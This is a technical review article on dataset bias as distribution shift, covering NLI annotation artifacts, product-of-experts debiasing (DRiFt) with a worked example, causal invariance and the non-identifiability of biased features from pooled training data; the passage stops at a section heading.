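# Dataset bias as distribution shift, and the limits of debiasing when the biased features are unknown

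## What dataset bias is and how it harms a trained model

Dataset bias is a correlation between an input feature and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A model that learns this correlation can score well on every test its developers run and still fail on data from another source. Debiasing means changing the data, the training objective or the model so that predictions rely less on the unreliable features. Several methods make real progress when someone can identify those features in advance, but it is much less clear whether any method works when no one can.

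The standard example is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To build two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical example, in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock and the worker's contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Workers often negated the premise because it was a quick way to write a contradiction. As a result, "not" predicts the label "contradiction" in the data, although a negated hypothesis need not contradict its premise. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by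 Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) notes that a trained model may then label "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats" as a contradiction.

Negation words are strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI's training data. Contradictions make up 76.1% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, compared with 30.0% of the other pairs (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*).

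### Why an ordinary test set misses the fault

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with its label yᵢ, ERM chooses the model f with the lowest average loss,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. Write P for the distribution that produces the training examples and Q for the distribution the model meets in use. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. With enough examples, a low average loss is good evidence of a low expected loss under P. It guarantees nothing about Q.

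Under P the word "not" is a useful predictor, and the average does not penalise its use. Examples where it predicts the wrong label are also rare. In the version of MNLI prepared for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs are entailments with a negation word in the hypothesis. A model could get every one of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

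Developers normally check a model on held-out examples, but they usually get these by splitting one collection at random. The held-out examples then also come from P and reflect the same crowd workers' habits. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that average accuracy therefore stays high during both model selection and final evaluation. Better training does not remove the bias. Jones and Glocker (2025) observe in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that it would show even in a "perfect" model, one with no errors on its training data or on validation data from the same distribution.

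Shuffling also removes evidence of which features are stable across data sources. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers evenly across the training and test sets, so one can no longer tell from the data which properties of the digits were stable from writer to writer.

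Exposing the fault requires examples on which the cue gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built such a set, HANS, for a different cue in NLI, the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all appear in it. In MNLI's training data, they counted 2,158 pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. HANS has many pairs for which the rule fails, such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Four models that did well on MNLI's test set mostly scored below 10% on such pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

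A drop in accuracy on new data can have other causes. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) discuss a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. If wheat grows more densely in the new region, the task is harder there even for a model trained in that region. They therefore prefer, where the data allow it, to compare two models on the same examples from Q, only one of which was trained with data from Q. Difficulty alone can hardly explain the HANS result, though. If the pairs were merely hard, accuracy would be near 50%, and scores near zero suggest that the model consistently applied a rule to pairs where it does not hold.

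### Early evidence from images and text

In an influential image-recognition study, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. This was partly because the datasets had different purposes, with some containing city scenes and others single objects. But the classifier also reached 61%, against 20% for guessing, on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. Caltech-101 had more side views, and ImageNet had more racing cars. Such differences made car classifiers perform worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without, fell from 53.4% when they were trained and tested on the same dataset to 27.5% when they were tested on others.

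Bigger and more varied collections have not removed these signatures. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three web-scale image datasets and a modern neural network. The network identified the right source for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they drew several pretend datasets from a single real one, and the network could only memorise individual images.

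In text datasets, Gururangan and colleagues tested for bias by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs and 53.9% of MNLI's correctly, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. Working in parallel, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same on ten NLI datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. They acknowledge that some of this accuracy could reflect knowledge of the world, because a hypothesis may be implausible whatever the premise, but much of it clearly comes from wording. In SNLI, generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" mark entailments, and the annotation guidelines had included "There are animals outdoors" as a model answer.

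A model that is given both sentences does not necessarily use a cue that is present in the data. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled them correctly. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar cues in NLI data written by language models, so they are not limited to data from hurried crowd workers.

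### Kinds of distribution shift

We write p for probabilities under P and q for probabilities under Q. The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and the kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change, so q(x) ≠ p(x), but the label for a given input does not, so q(y | x) = p(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and deployed at night, when images of the same things are darker. Under label shift, the label frequencies change, so q(y) ≠ p(y), but each label still goes with the same inputs, so q(x | y) = p(x | y). *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of medical diagnosis during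 an outbreak, when more people have the disease but it causes the same symptoms.

Dataset bias is a change between training and test data in the relation between a feature b of the input, such as the presence of "not" in the hypothesis, and the label y, so that p(y | b) ≠ q(y | b). Arjovsky et al. illustrate this with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can learn to classify by landscape and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. He et al. also call this change "label shift", which can be confusing because *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), which they cite for the term, uses it for a change in p(y) alone.

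The relation between one feature and the label can change while the relation between the full input and the label stays the same. A careful reader would label a given sentence pair the same way whether a crowd worker or an ordinary user wrote it, but P and Q differ in the mix of sentences in which "not" occurs. The NLI example is therefore a covariate shift with respect to the full input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the covariate shift assumption holds whenever the label is deterministic. A model with unlimited data and capacity could in principle learn a rule that works under both distributions, provided P covers the sentences that occur under Q. Real models have limited data and capacity, and can rely instead on a cue that works on most examples.

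Sometimes p(y | x) itself changes, and more data from P cannot help. When p(x) stays fixed, *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) and many other works call this concept shift. Arjovsky and colleagues built a change in p(y | x) into Colored MNIST, a set of red and green digits. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape gives the right label only 75% of the time, and made colour the better predictor in training. They then reversed the link between colour and label in the test data. Standard training produced a model with 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data.

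### Features, groups and test beds

A core feature keeps the same relation to the label from P to Q, while a biased feature's relation to the label changes. Many papers call biased features "spurious features" or "shortcuts", and Delzer and Bender complain that several research communities study the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own members. He et al. locate the bias in the feature's relation to the label, not in the feature itself. Deleting the word "not" from the data, for example, is no remedy, because the word carries meaning and a model that could not read it would be useless for inference.

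A group consists of the examples that share one combination of label and biased-feature value. MNLI has three labels, and a hypothesis either contains a negation word or does not, which makes six groups. An example is bias-conflicting if the biased feature points to the wrong label, as in an entailment that contains "never". Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, and it can be far below the average. Sagawa and colleagues measured both for standard training on three datasets:

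| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These models classified at least 99.9% of training examples correctly even in their worst group. They fit the rare examples but learned nothing from them that generalized reliably to new ones.

Six test beds recur in experiments on debiasing. The percentages for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments follow from the counts of LaBonte and colleagues.

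| Test bed | What the model predicts | Biased feature and its role |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Negation words go with contradiction |
| HANS | Entailment or not | Word overlap, a cue that fails on half of this challenge set for MNLI models |
| Colored MNIST | Whether a digit is below 5, with some labels flipped | Colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of cases in two training environments (parts of the data with different conditions), and in 10% at test |
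| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background, which suits the bird in 95% of training images |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender: 24% of the women are blond and 2% of the men |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Mention of a demographic identity: 16% of such comments are toxic, against 8% of the rest |

"Bias" here means an unreliable statistical relation, which may or may not concern social groups. It does in CelebA and CivilComments but not in Waterbirds, and a pneumonia detector that relies on hospital markings on an X-ray need not involve social groups either. Liu and He give the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias yet represents the world very poorly. But Jones and Glocker argue that any fairness problem becomes a distribution-shift problem once someone has decided which causal influences on the data are unfair, where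 Q represents the possibly hypothetical world without those influences.

A bias is known if someone can specify the biased features, or a good proxy for them, before training, and unknown otherwise. Every test bed in the table has a biased feature that a researcher has already named, so anyone can form the groups and measure accuracy on each. Real data don't come with a list of biased features. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that 85.2% of the hypotheses containing the phrase "video games" were labeled "contradiction". Someone listing suspect words for NLI would probably never think of "video games", though they would think of "not" at once.

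## The formal definition, and the correction available when the biased features are known

When the biased features are known, Bayes' rule gives a way to train a model that does not rely on them. He et al. derived this correction for NLI from a formal definition of dataset bias. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) independently developed the same method in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* and also applied it to questions about texts and images.

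### The definition

He and colleagues assume that two components, b(x) and g(x), together represent the input x. The biased component b covers things like the choice of particular words, and the core component g covers the meaning of the two sentences. The components are conditionally independent given the label. Among contradictions, for instance, the presence of "not" carries no information about g. The training distribution then factors as

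p(x, y) = p(g | y) p(y | b) p(b).

Under the deployment distribution Q, the core component keeps its relation to the label, so q(g | y) = p(g | y). The biased features also occur as often as before, so q(b) = p(b). Only the middle factor changes, so q(y | b) ≠ p(y | b). In the NLI example, ordinary users write "not" as often as crowd workers did, but the word no longer indicates a contradiction.

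He and colleagues call this label shift, but it does not fit the standard definition, because p(x | y) changes as "not" becomes rarer among contradictions, while p(y) may stay exactly the same. The standard definition does fit within a subset of examples that share one value of b. There the label frequencies move from p(y | b) to q(y | b), and g keeps its relation to the label.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* weights each training example by q(y)/p(y), which it estimates from a classifier's predictions on unlabeled data from Q. If contradictions are as common under Q as under P, every correct weight is 1 and the weighting changes nothing, however much the model relies on the word "not".

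In ordinary supervised learning, training includes no examples from Q, so b(x) is unknown. He et al. state that good performance on Q is then impossible without additional information. They take that information from earlier research on NLI, which had identified negation words and word overlap as unreliable cues.

### Deriving the correction

Bayes' rule and conditional independence give

p(y | x) ∝ p(b | y) p(g | y) p(y),

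where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that does not depend on y". Applying Bayes' rule again to p(b | y) and p(g | y) turns this into

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | b) p(y | g) / p(y).

Standard training approximates the left-hand side. On the right, p(y | b) is the unreliable part, and p(y | g)/p(y) is proportional to p(g | y), which stays the same under Q. A model of the reliable part alone would solve the problem, but Clark and colleagues note that one usually can't construct a version of the data that excludes the bias. No one knows how to represent a sentence pair's meaning without its words. But one can often easily build a bias-only model, such as a classifier trained only on the hypothesis.

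The method therefore trains a main model in combination with the bias-only model, multiplying their predicted probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one. This is known as a product of experts. Because the combined prediction has to match p(y | x) and the bias-only model already supplies p(y | b), the main model has to supply the remaining factor.

Both groups leave out the division by p(y). Clark and colleagues explain that the labels in MNLI are evenly distributed, so the term has no effect there. With uneven labels, the main model would learn p(g | y) rescaled over the labels, so it would predict as if all labels were equally common. Someone who knew the label frequencies under Q could correct for this by multiplying the model's predictions by them.

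### Training, loss and gradient

He and colleagues call their algorithm DRiFt, for "Debias by Residual Fitting". It has three steps:

1. Train a bias-only model on features I(x) that are insufficient for the task, such as the hypothesis alone.
2. Freeze that model. Train the main model on the full input, adding the two models' scores for each label before computing the loss.
3. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

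Adding scores is the same as multiplying probabilities, because a classifier turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Write s(k) for the bias-only model's probability for label k, m(k) for the main model's, and c(k) for their rescaled product. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss on an example with correct label y is

−log c(y) = −log s(y) − log m(y) + log Σₖ s(k) m(k).

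The term −log s(y) is constant because the bias-only model is frozen, and −log m(y) is the ordinary loss. The last term penalises the main model for putting its probability on the same labels as the bias-only model.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the main model's score for label k is c(k) − 1 if k is the correct label, and c(k) otherwise. In standard training, the derivative is the same except that m(k) replaces c(k).

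If the bias-only model predicts an example perfectly, then s(y) = 1 and c(y) = 1 whatever the main model predicts. The gradient is zero, so the main model learns nothing from the example. If the bias-only model instead gives each of K labels the probability 1/K, then c = m and the gradient is the same as in standard training. Most examples fall between these extremes, and the main model learns most from those that the bias-only model gets badly wrong.

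If the biased features predict every training label perfectly, the gradient is zero for every example. He et al. conclude that this case requires more information, such as additional or augmented data.

### A worked example

Suppose two labels are equally common, and two features, b and g, each point to one of them. In the training data, b points to the correct label 90% of the time and g 80% of the time, independently given the label. Observing b multiplies the odds of the label it points to by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and observing g multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. When the two disagree, which happens in 26% of examples, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of b's label. An ideal standard model therefore always predicts the label b points to. It scores 90% on P, and 50% on Q if b becomes random there.

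Suppose the developer knows about b and trains a bias-only model on it. That model accounts for the factor of 9, so the main model only has to supply the factor of 4 that comes from g. The main model therefore follows g and scores 80% on both distributions.

The gradients at the start of training, when the main model gives each label a probability of 0.5, show how this happens. In standard training, each example pushes up the score of its correct label with a strength of 0.5. Since b is right nine times out of ten, the model soon learns to follow it. With the frozen bias-only model in place, the push is 0.1 on examples where b is right and 0.9 on examples where it is wrong. Examples where b is right are nine times as common, so the pushes towards and away from b cancel exactly. The push towards g remains, but at about a third of its strength in standard training. He and colleagues did find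 that their models converged slowly, and they trained BERT, a pretrained language model, for eight passes over the data instead of four.

If the developer mistakes g for the biased feature, the same procedure removes the factor of 4 and leaves the factor of 9. The resulting model follows b:

| Model | Follows | Accuracy on P | Accuracy on Q | Average log loss on Q |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | b | 90% | 50% | 0.88 |
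| Corrected for b | g | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Corrected for g by mistake | b | 90% | 50% | 1.20 |

The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and always answering "50%" would score 0.69. The mistaken correction makes the same predictions as the standard model but has a higher log loss, because g no longer lowers its confidence when the two features disagree. A developer who used held-out data from P to choose between the two corrections would choose the mistaken one, because it scores ten points higher there than the right one.

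Even the right correction lowers accuracy by ten points if no shift occurs. If b is right with probability r on Q, the standard model's accuracy is r and the corrected model's is 80%, so the correction helps only if the shift lowers r from 90% to below 80%.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a general result of this kind for methods that remove information about a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's race, from a network's internal representation. They call such a method effective if it removes information that standard training would have kept, and harmless if it keeps everything that helps to predict the label at test time. A method can be effective only if the attribute helps to predict the label in the training data beyond what the core features provide, and harmless only if this isn't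 true in the test data. No method can therefore be both when P and Q are the same. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which can be small.

The correction can change an ideal model's predictions in the example because the labels are noisy. If the full input determines the label, p(y | x) is always 0 or 1, and dividing it by p(y | b) doesn't change the prediction. An ideal standard model would then already be correct on Q for every kind of input it had seen. Most NLI pairs are arguably close to this case. For them, the argument for the correction depends more on its effect on the gradient than on the formula, since the frozen bias-only model makes a real network less likely to rely on an easy cue before it learns a difficult rule.

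### Weighting the examples instead

The same definition suggests another correction. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, describe a method that weights each training example by 1/p(y | b), again using a bias-only model's estimate. Dividing the training distribution by p(y | b) gives

p(x, y) / p(y | b) = p(g | y) p(b),

which is proportional to a distribution in which every label is equally likely for each value of b. In the worked example, the weights are 1.1 where b is right and 10 where it is wrong, and the two kinds of example then count equally in total.

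Weighting fails when the data contain too few examples that go against the bias. Clark and colleagues showed a related weakness by adding a token to MNLI examples that rules out one of the three labels and is wrong 3% of the time. They weighted each example by 1 − s(y), a milder weight. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly uniform and the method did poorly. The product of experts worked well on the same data.

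### When the assumptions fail

Conditional independence is a strong assumption, and Clark and colleagues built a test in which it fails. They added a token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. In 80% of examples, the hypothesis ended in "0" and the token matched the label 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the hypothesis ended in "1" and the token was random. The bias-only model saw only the first token, so it made the same confident prediction in both cases. The main model had to cancel that prediction when the hypothesis ended in "1", and it learned to predict against the token. In those examples, it assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the token indicated, where an unbiased model would assign 33%.

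Their remedy, the "learned-mixin", raises the bias-only probabilities to a power w(x) that the main model computes for each example. In the test, w(x) fell to zero where the token was random and was about 1.9 elsewhere, and the average probability rose to 34.5%. But the main model can also set w(x) to zero everywhere and learn the bias itself, which sometimes happened on other data. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this, but they had to tune its strength on the test set because they had no other data with a suitable shift. The results with that penalty are therefore weak evidence of what a developer without data from Q could achieve.

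A second difficulty is that I(x), the input to the bias-only model, is a proxy for b(x). He and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss part of the bias, which the main model can then still use. I(x) may also contain useful information, which the correction removes along with the bias. For example, a bag-of-words model ignores word order but still narrows down what a sentence could mean. Using one as the bias-only model lowered the score of a simple NLI model, which also ignored word order, by about 16 points on ordinary MNLI data. In the extreme case, a "bias-only" model that can solve the whole task leaves the main model with nothing to learn.

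The bias-only model also has to be calibrated: its predicted probabilities must match the actual frequencies. Xiong and colleagues prove that once its calibration error exceeds a threshold, any further error makes the corrected model agree less often with the core rule. The worked example shows why there is a threshold. The correct confidence there is 90%, but the main model still follows g as long as the bias-only model's confidence is between about 69% and 97%. Below 69%, too much of the bias remains and the main model follows b. Above 97%, the correction is too strong and the main model predicts the opposite of b, which gives it 10% accuracy on P and 50% on Q.

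The bias-only model may well be overconfident, since it usually trains on the same examples as the main model. Xiong and colleagues found that existing bias-only models for MNLI and for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, were poorly calibrated. They rescaled these models' probabilities before training the main model, which improved accuracy on data from shifted distributions.

The corrected model is the best model for Q only if b is uninformative there. Under the definition's assumptions, the ideal prediction under Q is proportional to q(y | b) p(g | y), and the corrected model includes only p(g | y). In the worked example, if b were right 10% of the time on Q, the best model would predict the opposite of b and score 90%, compared with 80% for the corrected model. The corrected model misses that gain, but it doesn't require knowing q(y | b).

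The condition q(b) = p(b), by contrast, is not essential, because the main model learns p(g | y), which doesn't depend on how common the biased features are. This matters because HANS, one of the main tests of the method, violates the condition. All of its pairs have complete word overlap, while most MNLI pairs do not.

### When the biased variable is measured separately

In medicine, the source of a bias is often a recorded variable such as age or the type of scanner. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, treat this case as a regression problem. They assume that the expected outcome is a sum,

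E[Y | X, Z] = β₀ + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z),

where X is the image and Z the recorded variable. A network trained on images alone learns f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X], so it attributes to the image whatever part of Z's effect it can infer from the image. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. The remedy is to include Z in the network's final layer, refit that layer, and then average the predictions over the distribution of Z.

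To test this, they predicted heavy drinking from brain scans and resampled the training data so that age became misleading. On a test set in which age was balanced, the standard network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random drinker above a random non-drinker, fell from about 0.70 to 0.62. Including age recovered most of the loss, but only when the final layer was refitted on data not used to train the rest of the network. Methods that removed the correlation with age after training recovered little. They can also discard valid information, since age-related brain changes may affect disease risk.

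Pfeuffer and colleagues also show that the approach fails when Z is fully visible in X. Any function of Z can then move from f_Z to f_X without changing the fit, so the data don't determine the two effects separately. Biased features in text are fully visible in this way, because anyone can see whether a hypothesis contains "not". DRiFt avoids the ambiguity by training the bias-only model first and freezing it, which attributes to b everything that b alone can predict. This attribution is correct under conditional independence, because b then changes the odds by the same factor whether or not g is known. Without conditional independence, the bias-only model may also capture core information that happens to occur together with b.

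Measurement error causes problems here too. If the record of Z is noisy, part of the bias remains however much data one collects.

### Groups and causal graphs

Another common formulation divides the data into groups by label and biased feature, as Sagawa and colleagues did for MNLI. It assumes only that the distribution of examples within each group stays the same, q(x | y, b) = p(x | y, b), while the group sizes change. This assumption is weaker than those of He and colleagues because it allows b and g to be dependent within a label. Accuracy on Q is then the average of the group accuracies weighted by the new group sizes, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. In the worked example, the standard model scores 0% on the two groups where b is wrong, and the corrected model scores 80% on all four.

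The disadvantage of using groups is that the biased features must have few possible values, and each combination of feature values and label needs enough examples. Ten yes-or-no features and three labels already make 3,072 groups. A product of experts needs only a model that predicts the label from the biased features, which can be numerous or continuous.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines invariance causally. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a model f makes the same prediction, f(X(z)), whatever the value of z. For example, a sentiment classifier should give the same answer if "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food".

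Real data contain only one version of each input, so one can't check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical conditions that every invariant predictor must satisfy, and these depend on how the data arose:

- If the label causes the text, predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. MNLI is of this kind, because workers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it.
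- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a common cause links Z to the label, predictions must be independent of Z overall.

Imposing the wrong condition can do harm. In the worked example, the corrected model follows g, which is independent of b given the label but agrees with b on 74% of all training examples. A penalty for any overall dependence on b would therefore apply to the right model.

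Experiments support this. On MNLI, a penalty based on the first condition raised worst-group accuracy considerably and lowered average accuracy slightly, while a penalty based on the second brought no improvement. When the task was to recognise clothing reviews regardless of sentiment, the wrong penalty even made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. However, satisfying the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

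Veitch and colleagues also connect invariance to performance under shift. They consider shifts that preserve the causal structure and p(y) but change the non-causal association between Z and the label. Under some further conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on P also has the lowest loss on Q among invariant predictors. Other predictors may still do better on Q, because an invariant predictor does not use any part of the input that Z affects, even parts that would help under every such Q. They prove that the invariant predictor is the best choice against the worst possible shift only in special cases, notably when the association is "purely spurious", meaning that the affected parts add no information about the label once one knows Z and the rest of the input.

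Causal graphs also show biases that the definition of He and colleagues doesn't cover. Jones and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms, and Jones and Glocker give a medical example of each. First, a disease may be more common in one group because of unequal access to healthcare, which is close to a change in p(y | b). Second, patients in one region may be scanned at a later stage of the disease, when it looks different, so g depends on b even among patients with the same diagnosis. Third, a language model may extract diagnoses from medical reports less accurately in some languages than in others. Some training labels are then wrong, and dividing out p(y | b) does not correct them.

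### Biased features that the task needs

All these formulations require someone to decide which features count as biased. *Competency Problems* (2021) proposes that, in language understanding, every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious, because context can always change what a word contributes. Even "amazing" does not determine a review's sentiment, since "not" may precede it.

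Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tests this criterion on a toy language of restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a subject such as "the pizza", a verb phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective such as "delicious". Only the verb phrase and the adjective determine the sentiment. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts positive sentiment, although replacing it with "sushi" would never change the label. If negated and plain verb phrases are equally common in positive and in negative reviews, neither the verb phrase nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, although changing either one reverses it. Whether a feature predicts the label by itself therefore doesn't show whether it affects the label.

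Several frequencies must balance exactly for no single feature to predict the sentiment in the toy language, and a realistic language would need many more such coincidences. Almost every word will therefore correlate with the label, so the criterion can't identify which correlations are harmful. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be usefully defined without domain knowledge. Causal reasoning distinguishes "pizza" from the rest of the sentence, but it doesn't distinguish negation from the adjective because both affect the sentiment, even though researchers have mostly worried about negation.

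*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) classifies biased features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits the context would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A film director's name in a review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. Negation in NLI is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it, but only together with the rest of the sentence. Word overlap is similar, because replacing a shared word usually destroys an entailment.

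The choice of method depends on whether the biased feature is relevant to the task. Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap with an irrelevant feature, a "!!" planted at the end of the hypothesis. Erasing information about word overlap from a trained model's internal representation sharply reduced accuracy on the task, while erasing information about "!!" had little effect.

To test whether balancing the labels is enough, they also trained a model only on pairs with high word overlap, with equal numbers of each label, so that overlap could not predict the label. The model still did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially on entailments. Recognising an entailment between similar sentences often depends on knowing synonyms, while for dissimilar sentences it may require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels removes the misleading correlation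 but does not teach the model a skill it has seen no examples of.

RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on MNLI, correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailments in HANS, but 93.6% of the non-entailments with high overlap in MNLI's development set. Some of its errors on HANS therefore probably come from constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive, rather than from reliance on overlap. A higher score on HANS after debiasing could also reflect better handling of those constructions.

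A product of experts has an advantage over erasure here because the main model still sees the full input. It can learn what "not" does in context, while training no longer rewards it for treating the word as a sign of contradiction. Joshi and colleagues found that word overlap was slightly easier to extract from a model's representation after this kind of training than before, which doesn't indicate failure if the task requires the feature.

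Necessary features can also violate the derivation's assumption that the components are conditionally independent given the label. In one of Joshi and colleagues' artificial tasks, the label is 1 if either the first two symbols are identical or the symbol "2" appears somewhere, but not both. Once the label is known, the presence or absence of "2" completely determines whether the first two symbols match. Negation can behave similarly, since it reverses the meaning of what it applies to. Joshi and colleagues think the main problem with such features is that models fail to learn rare combinations, and they suggest adding more examples of those combinations or using larger pretrained models.

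## Why training data alone cannot show which features are biased

Every correction described so far starts with someone naming the biased features. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that an algorithm cannot, in general, find these features from the training data alone, because processes with different core features can produce exactly the same data.

### Two explanations of one dataset

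The counterexample has a label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, each of which is 0 or 1. X₁ matches the label in 75% of examples and X₂ in 85%. The data come from two environments of equal size, but nobody recorded which environment each example came from.

These data could have come from a process in which X₁ is the core feature. A fair coin flip determines X₁, and the label copies X₁ with probability 0.75. X₂ then copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, for an average of 0.85.

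In the other process, X₂ is the core feature. The coin flip determines X₂, and the label copies X₂ with probability 0.85. X₁ then copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, an average of 0.75.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the same four numbers either way:

| Which features match the label | If X₁ is core | If X₂ is core | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
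| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Only X₁ | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Only X₂ | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

The two labels are equally common in every row, so the table determines the whole joint distribution of X₁, X₂ and Y. No statistical test can distinguish the two processes, however many examples it uses. The conditional independence that He and colleagues assume doesn't help either, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given the label under both processes.

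The difference matters once the biased feature's relation to the label changes. Suppose the biased feature matches the label in only 10% of examples under Q. A model that follows X₁ then scores 75% if X₁ is core and 10% if X₂ is. A model that follows X₂ scores 10% if X₁ is core and 85% if X₂ is. Even a developer who knew the 10% figure, and knew that one of these two processes was at work but not which, could not guarantee an accuracy above about 55%. The rule that achieves this predicts the opposite of both features when they agree and follows X₁ 46% of the time when they disagree.

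Recording which environment each example came from would show which feature is core. If X₁ is core, it matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while X₂ matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. If X₂ is core, it matches the label 85% of the time in both, and the rate for X₁ differs between them. Pooling the data hides this difference because it leaves only the average rates.

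### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues treat the direct causes of the label as its core features, because interventions on other variables do not change the distribution of the label given its direct causes. They prove that, for any distribution of inputs and labels pooled from several environments, there is another process that produces the same distribution as the process that generated the data but has different core features. At least one of these was a biased feature in the original process.

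The proof swaps the roles of the features. Write v for the original core features and s for the biased ones. The new process first draws s, with the frequencies it has in the data. It then draws the label given s, by taking a random number between 0 and 1 and converting it into a label with the right conditional frequencies. In the counterexample, if X₂ = 1, a number up to 0.15 gives the label 0 and a larger number gives the label 1. Finally, the process draws v given the label and s. The result has the original distribution because

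p(s) p(y | s) p(v | y, s) = p(v, s, y),

which is the chain rule of probability and holds for every distribution. If there are several core features, it is enough to swap one of them. A similar difficulty is familiar from research on causal discovery, where a correlation between two variables doesn't show which of them causes the other.

The theorem shows that a rival process exists, but that process may be implausible. For Waterbirds, the background would determine the species label, and the label would determine the bird's shape. Anyone who knows what a waterbird is would reject this, but the pairs of images and labels don't contain that knowledge. The model has to get it some other way, such as through pretraining on other data or a person's choice of method.

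### The same test on images

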